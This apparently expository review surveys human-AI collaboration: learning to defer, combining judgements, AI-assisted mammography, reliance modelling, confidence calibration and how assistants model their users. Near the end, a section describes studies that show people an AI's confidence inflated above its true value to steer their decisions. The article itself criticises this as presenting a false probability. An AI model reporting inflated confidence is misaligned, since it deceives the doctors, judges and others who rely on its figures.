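A computer can't easily minimise $L$ directly, so Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer. Training rewards the system for favouring the correct answer and, on cases that the person got right, for also favouring "defer". With enough data, the system gives its best answer a weight of $p/(1+q)$ and "defer" a weight of $q/(1+q)$, where $p$ is the chance that the best answer is right and $q$ the chance that the person is. With the figures for the doctor, these weights are 0.35 and 0.41. "Defer" has the larger weight exactly when the person is more likely than the system to be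 right, so the system follows the optimal rule by choosing the option with the largest weight.

Training both parts together also lets the classifier specialise. A simple model may not be able to fit every kind of case, and it doesn't have to if the person handles some of them well. In 200 simulated problems of this sort, the best version of joint training beat a method that trained the parts separately by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Joint training can therefore produce something like Model A, even where training for accuracy alone would produce Model B.

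### People who differ, tire and change

To learn the rule, the system needs examples that include the case, the correct answer and the person's own decision. Organisations often have many cases with correct answers, but few that also record a person's decision. Mozannar and Sontag tested a way around this with 50,000 images without human decisions and 5,000 with them. They trained a program on the smaller set to predict when a person would be wrong, then used its predictions to fill in the larger set. The resulting system labelled 52% of new images itself and passed on the rest. Overall accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 95.2% for a simulated typical annotator working alone.

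Madras and colleagues suggest that the decisions could come from many people, since people's errors tend to follow common patterns. Pooling makes the data easier to collect, but it can work badly for someone whose errors are unusual. Suppose the person working with Model A has a colleague who gets 95% of type 1 cases right but only 50% of type 2. The two people average 65% on type 2, which is better than the model's 60%, so a system trained on both people's decisions will hand type 2 cases to whichever person it is working with. When that person is the colleague, the system and the colleague together get only 78 cases out of 100 right. Model A alone would get 81, the colleague alone 81.5, and a system that handed over type 1 cases instead would get 84.5.

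A deferral system can also be less fair than either the classifier or the person it combines. Mozannar and Sontag compared how often tweets in African-American English and other tweets were wrongly flagged as offensive. The rate for African-American English was higher by 23 percentage points with a classifier alone, 3 with a simulated moderator alone, and 45 when an earlier deferral method combined the two. Their own method did not do significantly better.

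A person's reliability can change within a morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared 83% of cancer-free cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues made the person's chance of being right depend on the time, and gave the system a running record of whether the person's latest answers were correct.

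In an image-labelling task, this improved accuracy by 0.9 to 3.5 points over ordinary deferral. The main test used simulated people whose accuracy rose and fell as that of three real annotators had. The gains were similar when Mou and colleagues replayed the annotators' actual answers, though one annotator's gain could have been chance. They also reported clear gains on chest X-rays, but in that test they had exaggerated the simulated radiologist's fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart.

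Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of decline. Without feedback on the person's answers, the system lost at most 0.36 points. Feedback helps more when someone departs from their usual pattern, but the system gets it only on cases it passes to them. If it stops sending cases to a tired person, it can't detect when they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally sending such a person a case to check. They also warn that an employer could use these records to monitor workers.

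Sending people more cases can tire them. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) therefore models a person's accuracy as depending on how much work they have already done, and sets upper and lower limits on their workload. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes a system that keeps learning while in use, and tests it with experts who come and go and whose accuracy drifts between perfect and random.

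Deferral also changes the mix of cases that people see. People may perform differently on a steady run of hard cases than on the ordinary ones where developers recorded their decisions, and the system's estimates of their performance would then be inaccurate from the first day of use.

### Using both judgements

A system that defers uses only one party's judgement on each case. If both have looked at a case, combining their answers may work better.

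Suppose the answer to a question is yes or no, both are equally likely beforehand, and the person and the machine make errors independently. Bayes' rule then combines their judgments by multiplying their odds. If the person is 80% sure of yes, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour. If the machine is 70% sure of no, its odds on yes are 3 to 7. The product is 12 to 7, which gives yes a probability of 63%. If the machine were instead 90% sure of no, the probability of yes would be 31%.

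The combination is useful because confidence varies from case to case. A rule based only on each party's overall accuracy would always choose the more accurate party's answer when the two disagreed, so it could never beat that party. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reports that Peng and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result of this kind.

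Steyvers and colleagues (2022) developed a Bayesian method for modelling and combining the predictions of people and AI. Campagner and colleagues object that such methods often need strong assumptions, for example that certain quantities are normally distributed, and that they reveal the conditions for synergy only indirectly.

*Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone*, from the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior, describes a simpler method used by Yáñez and colleagues (2025). They used logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, to combine the judgements of any number of people and machines, taking account of how confident each one was. They tested the method on recognising objects and on predicting the results of neuroscience experiments, a task in which language models already did better than human experts. Adding a person to a team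 of machines improved accuracy in both tasks, but in the neuroscience task only when the method included confidence ratings.

The method requires that people and machines tend to make different mistakes, and that each be more confident when they are more likely to be right. A person who is always 90% sure may be very accurate, but their confidence is no help in deciding when to overrule a machine.

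The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a much larger test, with more than 2,100 written patient cases and over 40,000 diagnoses by medical professionals and five language models. Groups of AI models did better than 85% of the individual professionals on average, but when the models failed, a professional often knew the answer. Mixed groups were the most accurate. Adding one AI model to a group of people, or one person to a group of models, substantially improved the group's results.

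The advantage was greatest for open-ended questions with many possible answers. One likely reason is that a diagnosis can be wrong in many ways, so when two members of a group give the same answer, that answer is more likely to be right.

However, the groups existed only in simulation. The researchers combined diagnoses that people and models had made separately, so no doctor saw a model's answer. In a clinic, a doctor who sees the model's diagnosis first may repeat its mistakes, so the two judgements would no longer be independent.

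### The conditions for beating both parties

Campagner and colleagues worked out the exact conditions for synergy when a person makes a judgement, sees the AI's answer and then makes a final decision. If the person never changes an answer that the AI agrees with, only their disagreements matter. Each time the person overrules the AI, the team gains one correct answer relative to the AI if the person is right and loses one if the AI is right. The team therefore beats the AI only if the person is right in more than half of these cases (human correction). Similarly, it beats the person only if the AI is right in more than half of the disagreements where the person adopts its answer (algorithmic correction).

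The paper tests these conditions on seven clinical datasets. One comes from 12 radiologists who classified knee scans with help from a simulated AI:

| Who was right at first | Final decision followed the person | Final decision followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person | 202 | 21 |
| Only the AI | 238 | 46 |

In their final decisions, the radiologists followed the AI 67 times and were right in 46 of those cases, so they improved on their own judgements. But they overruled the AI 440 times and were right in only 202. Their final accuracy was 77%, compared with 76% for their first judgements and 80% for the AI. This counts as augmentation because they did better than on their first judgements, but not as synergy because they did worse than the AI.

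People occasionally reject an answer that they and the AI both gave. Let $C_H$ be the number of times the person was right to overrule the AI minus the number of times they were wrong to, and let $C_A$ be the equivalent figure for following the AI. Let $W$ be the number of shared correct answers that the final decision abandoned, minus the number of shared errors that it put right. Synergy then occurs exactly when

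$$C_H > W \quad \text{and} \quad C_A > W$$

In a dataset on spinal fractures, $C_H$ was 36, $C_A$ was 33 and $W$ was 6. The final decisions were 88% accurate, compared with 79% for the doctors' first judgements and 78% for a real AI system. This is the largest gain of the seven, but it comes from only 12 X-ray images.

Synergy occurred in three of the seven datasets, those in which the people's first judgements were more accurate than the AI's. In the other four, the AI was more accurate and human correction failed. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI may discourage people from correcting it.

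Their own counts suggest a different explanation. In the four datasets without synergy, people overruled the AI often, but too often when it was right. Radiologists who misjudged a knee scan that the AI got right kept their wrong answer 84% of the time, and the figure in the other three datasets was between 59% and 66%. Neither explanation is secure, because only two of the seven datasets involved a real AI system and none came from an experiment that varied the AI's accuracy to see how people responded.

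Synergy is also an incomplete measure of whether a team is worth having. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that it is relative to how well the person and the AI do alone. A team that gets 58% of cases right has achieved synergy if the person alone gets 50% and the AI alone 55%, even if none of these is good enough to use. The measure also ignores how much work the person has to do. Combining judgements requires the person to look at every case, whereas deferral lets them skip some, and in many hospitals this reduction in work is a large part of deferral's appeal.

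### Sharing out mammograms

Breast screening provides the best evidence from practice. In Sweden's national programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram independently. A randomised trial there compared this with a system that used AI to sort mammograms by risk. The software flagged higher-risk images for extra scrutiny, and lower-risk images needed only one reading (The Straits Times, *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*).

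Nearly 106,000 women took part. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled test. A division of labour that saved work by missing cancers would raise this rate. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports the final results:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
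|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who got a clear result | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial therefore shows that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse by this measure, but doesn't prove that it was better. Screening with AI also detected a larger share of cancers without more false alarms, and earlier results from the same project showed that it reduced radiologists' workload.

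This is a simpler division of labour than learning to defer. The software sorted images by risk without estimating how likely a particular radiologist was to be right, and a radiologist still read every image. The trial had no AI-only group, so it can't show synergy in the strict sense, but it shows that a hospital system can move human effort from easy cases to hard ones without an obvious loss of safety.

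The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced. A larger test is now under way in England. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that a programme launched in November will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

### Predicting what scientists will discover

In all these cases, the person and the machine work on the same question. In research, they can also divide the questions between them. In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, Sourati and Evans (2023) model which scientists know about which topics. They use the model to predict what people will discover next and to suggest ideas that people are likely to miss.

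The model is a network in which each published paper links its authors with the materials and properties it mentions. A program takes random walks through the network, starting from a property such as the ability to turn heat into electricity. It picks a random paper that mentions the property, then an author or material from that paper, then another paper that includes the same author or material, and so on. If many walks lead from a property to a material, some scientists probably know about both or have co-authors who do. A neural network learns from these walks how closely each material is related to the property, and the 50 closest materials become the predictions.

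Sourati and Evans tested the method by giving it only papers published before a certain year and checking how many of its predictions scientists later reported. They compared it with an earlier method that learned from the text of abstracts and ignored the authors. The new method's predictions were about twice as precise for three energy-related properties and 43% more precise for new uses of existing drugs against 100 diseases.

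The largest gain was for COVID-19 treatments and vaccines, where Sourati and Evans report an improvement of up to 400%. Within a year, 36–38% of the new method's predictions had entered clinical trials, compared with 10% for the text-based method, which is an improvement of 260–280%. *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences* (Sourati and Evans, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, gave the improvement as 260% in its summary.

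A drug counted as a success here if it entered a trial, whether or not it worked. The method was therefore predicting which drugs scientists would think worth testing, so information about scientists unsurprisingly helped. It also predicted fairly well who would make a discovery. Of the 50 researchers it ranked highest for each of two energy-related properties, an average of 40% published a relevant discovery within a year.

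Knowledge of the scientists explains only part of the gain. A version that ignored authors and followed only materials and properties still did much better than the text-based method, perhaps because it left out the vague words in titles and abstracts. Author information helped most when there was little published research on a property.

### Proposing what scientists will miss

The same network can also help find materials that researchers are likely to overlook. Sourati and Evans score each material on its plausibility, judging by the published text, and on its distance from the property in the network of authors. A setting, $\beta$, controls the balance between these scores. At 0, only plausibility counts. Negative values favour materials that specialists in the property already know about, and positive values favour materials that they are unlikely to come across. Sourati and Evans call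 these "alien" hypotheses.

The idea comes from the information scientist Don Swanson, who noticed that one body of research linked Raynaud's disorder to thick blood while another showed that fish oil makes blood thinner. No one was working in both fields, so no one had suggested fish oil for Raynaud's. Later experiments supported its use as a treatment.

A whole list of such suggestions is much harder to validate, because the method is designed to pick ones that few people will test. Sourati and Evans first checked that scientists overlooked them. As $\beta$ rose, fewer of the suggestions appeared in later research, and those that did usually took longer to appear. For COVID-19, scientists took up none of the suggestions in the period studied when $\beta$ was above 0.4. But bad suggestions would produce the same pattern, since scientists also tend not to publish discoveries that don't exist.

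To judge the ideas, Sourati and Evans calculated scores from existing scientific theory. For materials that turn heat into electricity, they used a physics simulation of the power factor, one component of how well such a material performs. For diseases, they measured how close a drug was to the disease in a network of interacting proteins. They could produce scores for only about 45% of the properties they studied.

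On average, these scores held up until $\beta$ reached about 0.4, whereas the share of suggestions that scientists went on to discover fell sharply once $\beta$ became positive. For some values of $\beta$, the suggestions scored higher than scientists' published discoveries. The best balance was usually between 0.2 and 0.3. These scores are a better test than counting later publications, because an untried idea can still score well.

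The evaluation still compares one set of predictions with another. A drug can be close to a disease in a protein network and still be ineffective or unsafe, and a good power factor doesn't guarantee a useful material. Sourati and Evans did not make any of the materials or test any of the drugs, so the evidence that their method can predict what scientists will do is much stronger than the evidence that it can find good ideas they would miss. A direct test would be to give laboratories a mix of alien and conventional suggestions, without saying which were which, and compare how many of each worked.

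## Predicting how people will use the machine's advice

In many jobs a person makes the decision and the machine only advises. A judge can ignore a risk score, as a doctor can a suggested diagnosis. The result depends partly on reliance, meaning how far the person follows the advice. A system that predicts reliance can use the prediction to choose what advice to show and when.

### Following the right advice

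Suppose an AI system is right in 80% of cases. Without help, a person would be right in 70% of the cases that the AI gets right and in 50% of those it gets wrong, or 66% overall. With help, the person follows 90% of the right recommendations and falls back on their own answer for the rest. If they also follow 60% of the wrong ones, the joint accuracy is

$$0.8\,(0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.7) + 0.2\,(0.4 \times 0.5) = 81.6\%$$

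This is synergy, because it beats both the person and the AI alone. If the person follows 95% of the wrong recommendations, accuracy falls to 78.1%, and they would do better to let the AI decide. The two options are equally accurate when the person follows 76% of the wrong recommendations. Relying too little on the AI also lowers accuracy. Someone who followed 60% of both the right and the wrong recommendations would score 74.4%.

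The person who scores 81.6% follows 84% of all the advice they see. Someone who followed 84% of the right advice and 84% of the wrong advice would score only 77.8%, so the overall rate of reliance is a poor measure of decision quality. In this example, people who follow right and wrong advice equally often can never beat the AI. Schoeffer (2025) also stresses the difference between how often people follow advice and how well they decide.

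### Deciding whether to show advice

Advice helps when it corrects a wrong answer and does harm when it talks someone out of a right one. If $p$ is the probability that the advice on a particular case is right, showing it changes the expected accuracy by

$$p\,f_r\,(1-h_r) \;-\; (1-p)\,f_w\,h_w$$

Here $f_r$ and $f_w$ are the probabilities that the person follows right and wrong advice, and $h_r$ and $h_w$ are the probabilities that their own answer would be right in each case. With the numbers above, the system should show a recommendation whenever $p$ is above 0.53 to someone who follows 60% of wrong advice, and whenever $p$ is above 0.64 to someone who follows 95% of wrong advice. It should withhold more of its advice from the second person, even though the advice is equally accurate for both.

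A reliance model uses a person's past decisions to estimate how likely they are to accept advice. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) uses such a model in a method called TeamRules, which shows a recommendation only if one of its rules covers the case and the person has at least a 50% chance of accepting it. Likely acceptance alone is a poor test because over-reliant people also accept wrong advice, so TeamRules chooses its rules to reduce the team's expected errors. It also adds a penalty for disagreements that the person would have to resolve. The person makes every decision, unlike with a system that decides some cases itself and defers the rest.

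### Well-timed advice about defendants

A system can also ask for the person's answer first and use it to decide whether advice is worth showing. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) tested this on predictions of whether defendants released before trial would commit another crime or fail to appear in court. Data from an earlier experiment suggested that advice was not always worth showing. People's first estimates were more accurate than the algorithm's in 36% of cases, and in about a third of those, seeing the algorithm's estimate made theirs worse.

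Noti and Chen trained a classifier on 6,250 predictions by 250 people to recognise when the algorithm's estimate was likely to be better than the person's. Then 1,096 online workers each estimated the risk for 50 defendants. The score below is 1 minus the squared error, averaged over all the estimates:

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Score | How often they adopted it exactly |
|---|---|---|
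| Never | 0.719 | – |
| At random times | 0.755 | 68% |
| Always, after their own estimate | 0.770 | 31% |
| When the classifier recommended it | 0.781 | 74% |
| Only when it really was better | 0.825 | 72% |

The classifier chose correctly 74% of the time, and people did significantly better with it than with constant advice. They did slightly worse than the algorithm alone, which scored about 0.80. They beat the algorithm on a second measure, 1 minus the absolute error, but that measure favors extreme guesses. For a defendant with a 30% risk, a guess of zero scores 0.70 on average, while a guess of 30% scores only 0.58.

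The practical improvement is modest. About three in ten defendants in the data broke their release terms, so anyone who answered 30% every time would have scored about as well as the people with well-timed advice. Compared with constant advice, advice timed by the classifier cut the share of compliant defendants rated as high risk from 38% to 23%, but raised the share of violators rated as low risk from 42% to 51%.

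People responded more strongly to advice when they saw less of it. Noti and Chen call this the scarcity effect, and it appeared even within the group that got advice at random times. Constant advice also made people imitate the algorithm. The algorithm never predicted a risk of zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost stopped predicting zero too, although it had been one of their more accurate predictions. People who got well-timed advice still predicted zero 11% of the time. So giving advice less often may better preserve the strengths that people have and the algorithm lacks.

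### Choosing a kind of help

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), participants decided which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person, given that person's health and goals. The system could offer nothing, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button to request both the recommendation and the explanation.

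The researchers recorded 142 people receiving different kinds of help. They used reinforcement learning to find the best kind for each of 64 situations. The situations differed in the concept the question tested, whether the AI was right, how well the person had done so far, and the person's "need for cognition", or how much they like effortful thinking.

In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the policy trained for accuracy beat a system that always gave a recommendation and an explanation. Some groups achieved synergy, meaning they did better with the policy than either people or the AI did alone. In the first experiment, people high in need for cognition got 75% right with the policy, compared with 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI. In the second, people low in need for cognition got 77% right with the policy, compared with 73% for the AI.

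However, the researchers gave the policy information about whether the AI was right on each question, and the policy often withheld help when the AI was wrong. No real system has this information, so the results show what might be possible with near-perfect knowledge of the AI's errors. Even then, much of the potential gain went unused. In the first experiment, a person who followed every correct recommendation and got 59% of the remaining questions right would have scored 88%.

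The model of the person seems to have added little to accuracy, since the accuracy policies for people high and low in need for cognition did not differ significantly. The model mattered more for the button, which people low in need for cognition clicked only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. For the low group, having the button was almost the same as having no help. Buçinca and colleagues also trained a policy to help people learn the task, but it beat the accuracy policy on later questions only in the first experiment, and only for people low in need for cognition.

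In an account by Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, Buçinca connects these results with laws such as the European Union's AI Act. These laws require human oversight of high-stakes systems on the assumption that a person will catch the machine's mistakes. People don't provide that protection when they accept wrong advice they could have corrected.

### Finding out who over-relies

Need for cognition is measured with a questionnaire, but a system can also track how people use its advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had people solve logic puzzles by choosing medicines for sick aliens. The advice came either before or after the person's own answer. In an experiment with 316 people, those under time pressure answered faster when the advice came first, but also followed more of the wrong advice. People who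 over-relied on the advice in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too.

Asking people to answer before they see the machine's advice can reduce over-reliance, but it takes time and may lead them to dismiss good advice. In data from Campagner and colleagues, radiologists reading knee scans answered first, and they mostly kept their wrong answers when the AI was right.

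Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, identified over-reliers quickly by using probe questions, which are puzzles on which the system deliberately gives wrong advice. After two probes, about six minutes into the session, a simple model predicted with 92% accuracy whether someone was in the more over-reliant half of the group. Adding response times and personality scores did not improve the prediction.

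The system then showed over-reliers advice first when the AI was certain and no advice when it was uncertain. It usually showed the other half advice first even when the AI was uncertain, because they could recognise a wrong suggestion and still use it to find the right answer quickly.

In a first experiment with 147 people, over-reliers scored 4 percentage points above the AI with the policy tailored to them and 3 points below it when advice always came first, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). In a second experiment, where the system adapted sooner, the policy improved over-reliers' accuracy and made little difference to the others. Like the exercise study, these experiments made the AI uncertain exactly when it was wrong. Probes would also be hard to use in a clinic. Wrong advice about a current patient could do harm, so doctors would need to practise on old cases.

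Some systems slow people down instead of hiding advice. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) adapted help to the user's current level of trust and reduced over-reliance by adding forced pauses.

### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

An explanation should let people check a recommendation before they accept it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, using three tasks and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People did better with the AI than without it, but adding explanations didn't improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, whether right or wrong. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) summarise the wider research similarly in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*.

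Suppose explanations lead the person in the opening example to follow 95% of the right advice instead of 90%, and 80% of the wrong advice instead of 60%. Joint accuracy then falls from 81.6% to 80.8%.

The second experiment by Buçinca and colleagues suggests that people can over-rely on a machine's advice even when they think about it, which complicates the common view that over-reliance comes from thinking too little. People low in need for cognition learned more when they saw only explanations than when they also saw recommendations, which suggests that they were thinking about the content. But they also followed more wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, its explanation could mislead even a careful reader because it was true but missed the point, such as that running provides intense exercise when the fictional person wanted flexibility.

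### Confidence that separates right from wrong

People can also use the AI's stated confidence to decide when to follow its advice. Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. But an AI that is right on 66% of questions and always reports 66% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help people spot its mistakes.

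Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, therefore studied how well an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They measured this by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. If a person is always right with probability $c$ and the AI with probability $\theta$, the best possible use of the AI's confidence gives a joint accuracy of

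$$c\,[\theta\,\Phi(r) + (1-\theta)\,\Phi(r+d)] + \theta\,[1-\Phi(r)]$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $d$ is the distance between the AI's average confidence on right and wrong answers, in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. The value of $r$ marks the point at which the person should switch from their own answer to the AI's:

$$r = \frac{\text{logit}(c) - \text{logit}(\theta)}{d} - \frac{d}{2}$$

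In their experiment, 110 people watched moving dots and chose the most common of four colours. They saw one of five simulated AIs' answer and confidence, could change their own answer, and then learned the correct one. The last column below comes from putting each group's unaided accuracy into the formula:

| AI's accuracy | Separation | People alone | People with AI | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
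| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

With the AI's accuracy fixed at 0.66, better separation raised people's final accuracy from 0.67 to 0.78. The AI with an accuracy of 0.55 helped people more than three of the more accurate AIs did. People also came close to the best result the formula allows, but they had 100 rounds with immediate feedback to learn what the confidence figures meant, whereas a doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right.

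### Advice that repeats what the person knows

Even well-calibrated advice can mislead a person who misjudges how much of it is new. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A patient flagged by either one has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag the patient on independent evidence, the chance is 83%.

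If both flags come from the same shadow on the same scan, the AI's flag adds no information, and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats it as independent confirmation will believe the chance is 83%, a mistake called correlation neglect. A researcher interviewed by MIT IDE reports finding this mistake in people who work with AI. Amin and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances.

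Their model predicts when this will happen. A person and an AI each estimate an unknown quantity, such as the price of a house. The accuracy of an estimate is its precision, the inverse of its variance. The person's information has precision $\tau_H$, the AI's has $\tau_A$, and what everyone knows beforehand has $\tau_0$. The overlap, $\lambda$, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The expected squared errors are

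$$L_H = \frac{1}{\tau_0+\tau_H}, \qquad L_{AI} = \frac{1}{\tau_0+\tau_A}, \qquad L_{joint} = \frac{1}{T} + \frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2}$$

where $T = \tau_0+\tau_H+\tau_A$. The joint figure is for a person who treats the AI's evidence as entirely new, and its second term is the penalty for overlap.

When less than half of the AI's evidence is familiar, its advice always improves on the person's own estimate. When more than half is familiar, a weak AI does harm, and its advice helps only if

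$$\tau_A > (\tau_0+\tau_H)(2\lambda-1)$$

A strong enough AI does better alone than the person does with its advice. This happens when

$$2\lambda\,\tau_A\,(\tau_0+\tau_A) > \tau_H\,T$$

If $\tau_0$ and $\tau_H$ are both 1, the thresholds work out as follows:

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Never | $\tau_A$ below 2.19 | Above 2.19 |
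| 0.6 | $\tau_A$ below 0.40 | 0.40 to 1.21 | Above 1.21 |
| 0.85 | $\tau_A$ below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

With these values, synergy is impossible once overlap exceeds 0.75. At an overlap of 0.6, an AI should replace the person if it is 21% more precise than they are, but at 0.3 it would have to be more than twice as precise.

These thresholds for replacement exist only because the person fails to allow correctly for the overlap. A person who allowed for it correctly would always do at least as well with the AI's advice as the AI does alone. Training people to spot repeated evidence would therefore raise the thresholds. Training the AI on what people tend to miss would also raise them, by reducing the overlap.

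The model is a guide to what to measure, but a hospital couldn't yet use it to decide whether to replace anyone. It assumes that the person knows exactly how precise the AI is and never learns to combine the two estimates better. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real jobs to future work.

A press release about the project, WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, adds that some distrust of the AI can offset correlation neglect. With an overlap of 0.85 and all three precisions equal to 1, the person's expected squared error is 0.50 without the AI and 0.52 if they take its estimate at face value. The error falls to 0.49 if they give the estimate only a quarter of the weight it seems to deserve.

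### Showing more confidence than the AI has

If the wrong amount of trust can improve decisions, designers may be tempted to produce it by changing the confidence figures people see. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this by training a model on thousands of interactions to predict how people would use an AI's advice, then using that model to alter the confidence shown. Across four tasks, people's final answers improved when the confidence shown was higher than the AI's actual confidence. Li and Steyvers cite the work as an exception to the usual finding that better calibration helps.

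This can work because people often give advice too little weight. Suppose someone treats a stated confidence of 80% as if it were 67%, and 94% as if it were 80%. They are 70% sure of one answer, and the AI is 80% sure of the other. If their errors are independent, multiplying their odds as before gives the AI's answer a 63% chance of being right. If the AI states its true confidence of 80%, the person gives its answer only a 46% chance and keeps their own. If it states 94%, they give its answer the correct 63% chance and switch.

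The argument for inflating the AI's stated confidence is that people discount it, so they end up with a more accurate belief than the honest figure would give them. This works only if they discount advice by the expected amount. A colleague who takes figures at face value, and is 90% sure of the opposite answer, should give the AI's answer a 31% chance. Shown 94%, they give it 64% and switch when they shouldn't. Inflation may also stop working as people notice how often "94%" is wrong and discount the figure more.

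The improvement in accuracy is a benefit, but it doesn't justify presenting a false number as a probability, particularly to a doctor or judge who has to answer for the decision. People can't agree to the adjustment without knowing about it, and once they know, they may read the figures differently. A designer could use the same reliance model to choose when to show an unadjusted figure, or to tell people that they tend to undervalue good advice. Noti and Chen kept their risk algorithm separate from the classifier that timed its advice so that they could train the algorithm only to be accurate, and never to push people towards a particular decision.

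## Language-model assistants that model their users

A tool that advises on one kind of decision can work with only a few facts about its user, such as how often they accept wrong advice. A chat assistant takes requests on any subject, often from people who leave out much of what they want. Its user model can take three forms. It can be written text, such as a list of preferences in the prompt, the text the language model reads before it replies. It can be a pattern in the network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a conversation. Or it can be behaviour learned in training, where the assistant asks, checks and adapts without keeping a separate record of the user. One assistant may have all three, but users can read and correct written text far more easily than the other two.

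### Notes from earlier conversations

*MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written notes about a user improve later work with that user. Each simulated user had three preferences about how the assistant should behave, such as short answers with the main points at the end, and brought it 20 problems, one per session. After each session, the assistant wrote down what it had learned about the user's preferences, and these notes became part of its prompt for the next session.

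Users of Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model tested, ended with the right answer 46.4% of the time with notes and 41.8% without. With notes, they corrected the assistant about twice per session instead of three times, and the number of corrections fell fastest in the first five sessions. Mem0, an existing memory system, reached 43.3%. It tended to store facts from the answers, while the new notes recorded how the user liked to work.

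Poor notes can make a model perform worse. When a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, used its own notes, its result fell from 36.2% to 35.2%. Mehri and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning, with a second language model scoring each set of notes on whether it covered every correction the user had made and added nothing false. This training raised the result to 39.6%.

The simulated users followed a rule that favours assistants with memory. If the assistant gave a correct explanation in the wrong style, the users ignored it and restated their preference. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that real people may still learn from such a reply, so the gain in correct answers is probably overstated. The drop in corrections depends less on this rule.

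Notes about style also leave out why someone wants something done. The record of goals that Molinaro and colleagues propose would include these reasons and mark which goals the user has approved and which the system has only guessed. Without that distinction, an assistant could keep treating an early guess as a fact because it is in the notes.

### Reading the activations

A network may also form an implicit model of its user. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) examined whether the activations of Llama 2 Chat, an open model with 13 billion parameters, held estimates of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Few real conversations are labeled with these attributes, so they had language models play users of each type and generated between 2,400 and 4,500 conversations per attribute.

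After the user's last message they added the words "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, and recorded the activations at the final word. In each layer of the network, these are a list of 5,120 numbers, $x$. A linear probe is a simple classifier that turns the list into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta \cdot x}}$$

Here $\theta$ is a list of weights learned from the labelled conversations, $\theta \cdot x$ is the weighted sum, and $p$ is the probability that the user belongs to one group, such as adolescents.

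Researchers can also use the weights to change the activations. If the weighted sum for "adolescent" is −1, the probe gives a probability of 0.27. Adding a multiple of the weights to $x$ might raise the sum to 3 and the probability to 0.95. If the network uses this pattern when it replies, it should now answer as though it were talking to an adolescent.

Chen and colleagues got the strongest effects from a second set of probes, trained on activations at the end of the user's own message, just before the network answers. For each attribute, they asked 30 questions and generated two answers to each, under opposite settings. GPT-4 then matched the answers to the settings, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

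| Attribute | Reading accuracy of probe | Word-count classifier | Answers matched to setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% | 97% |

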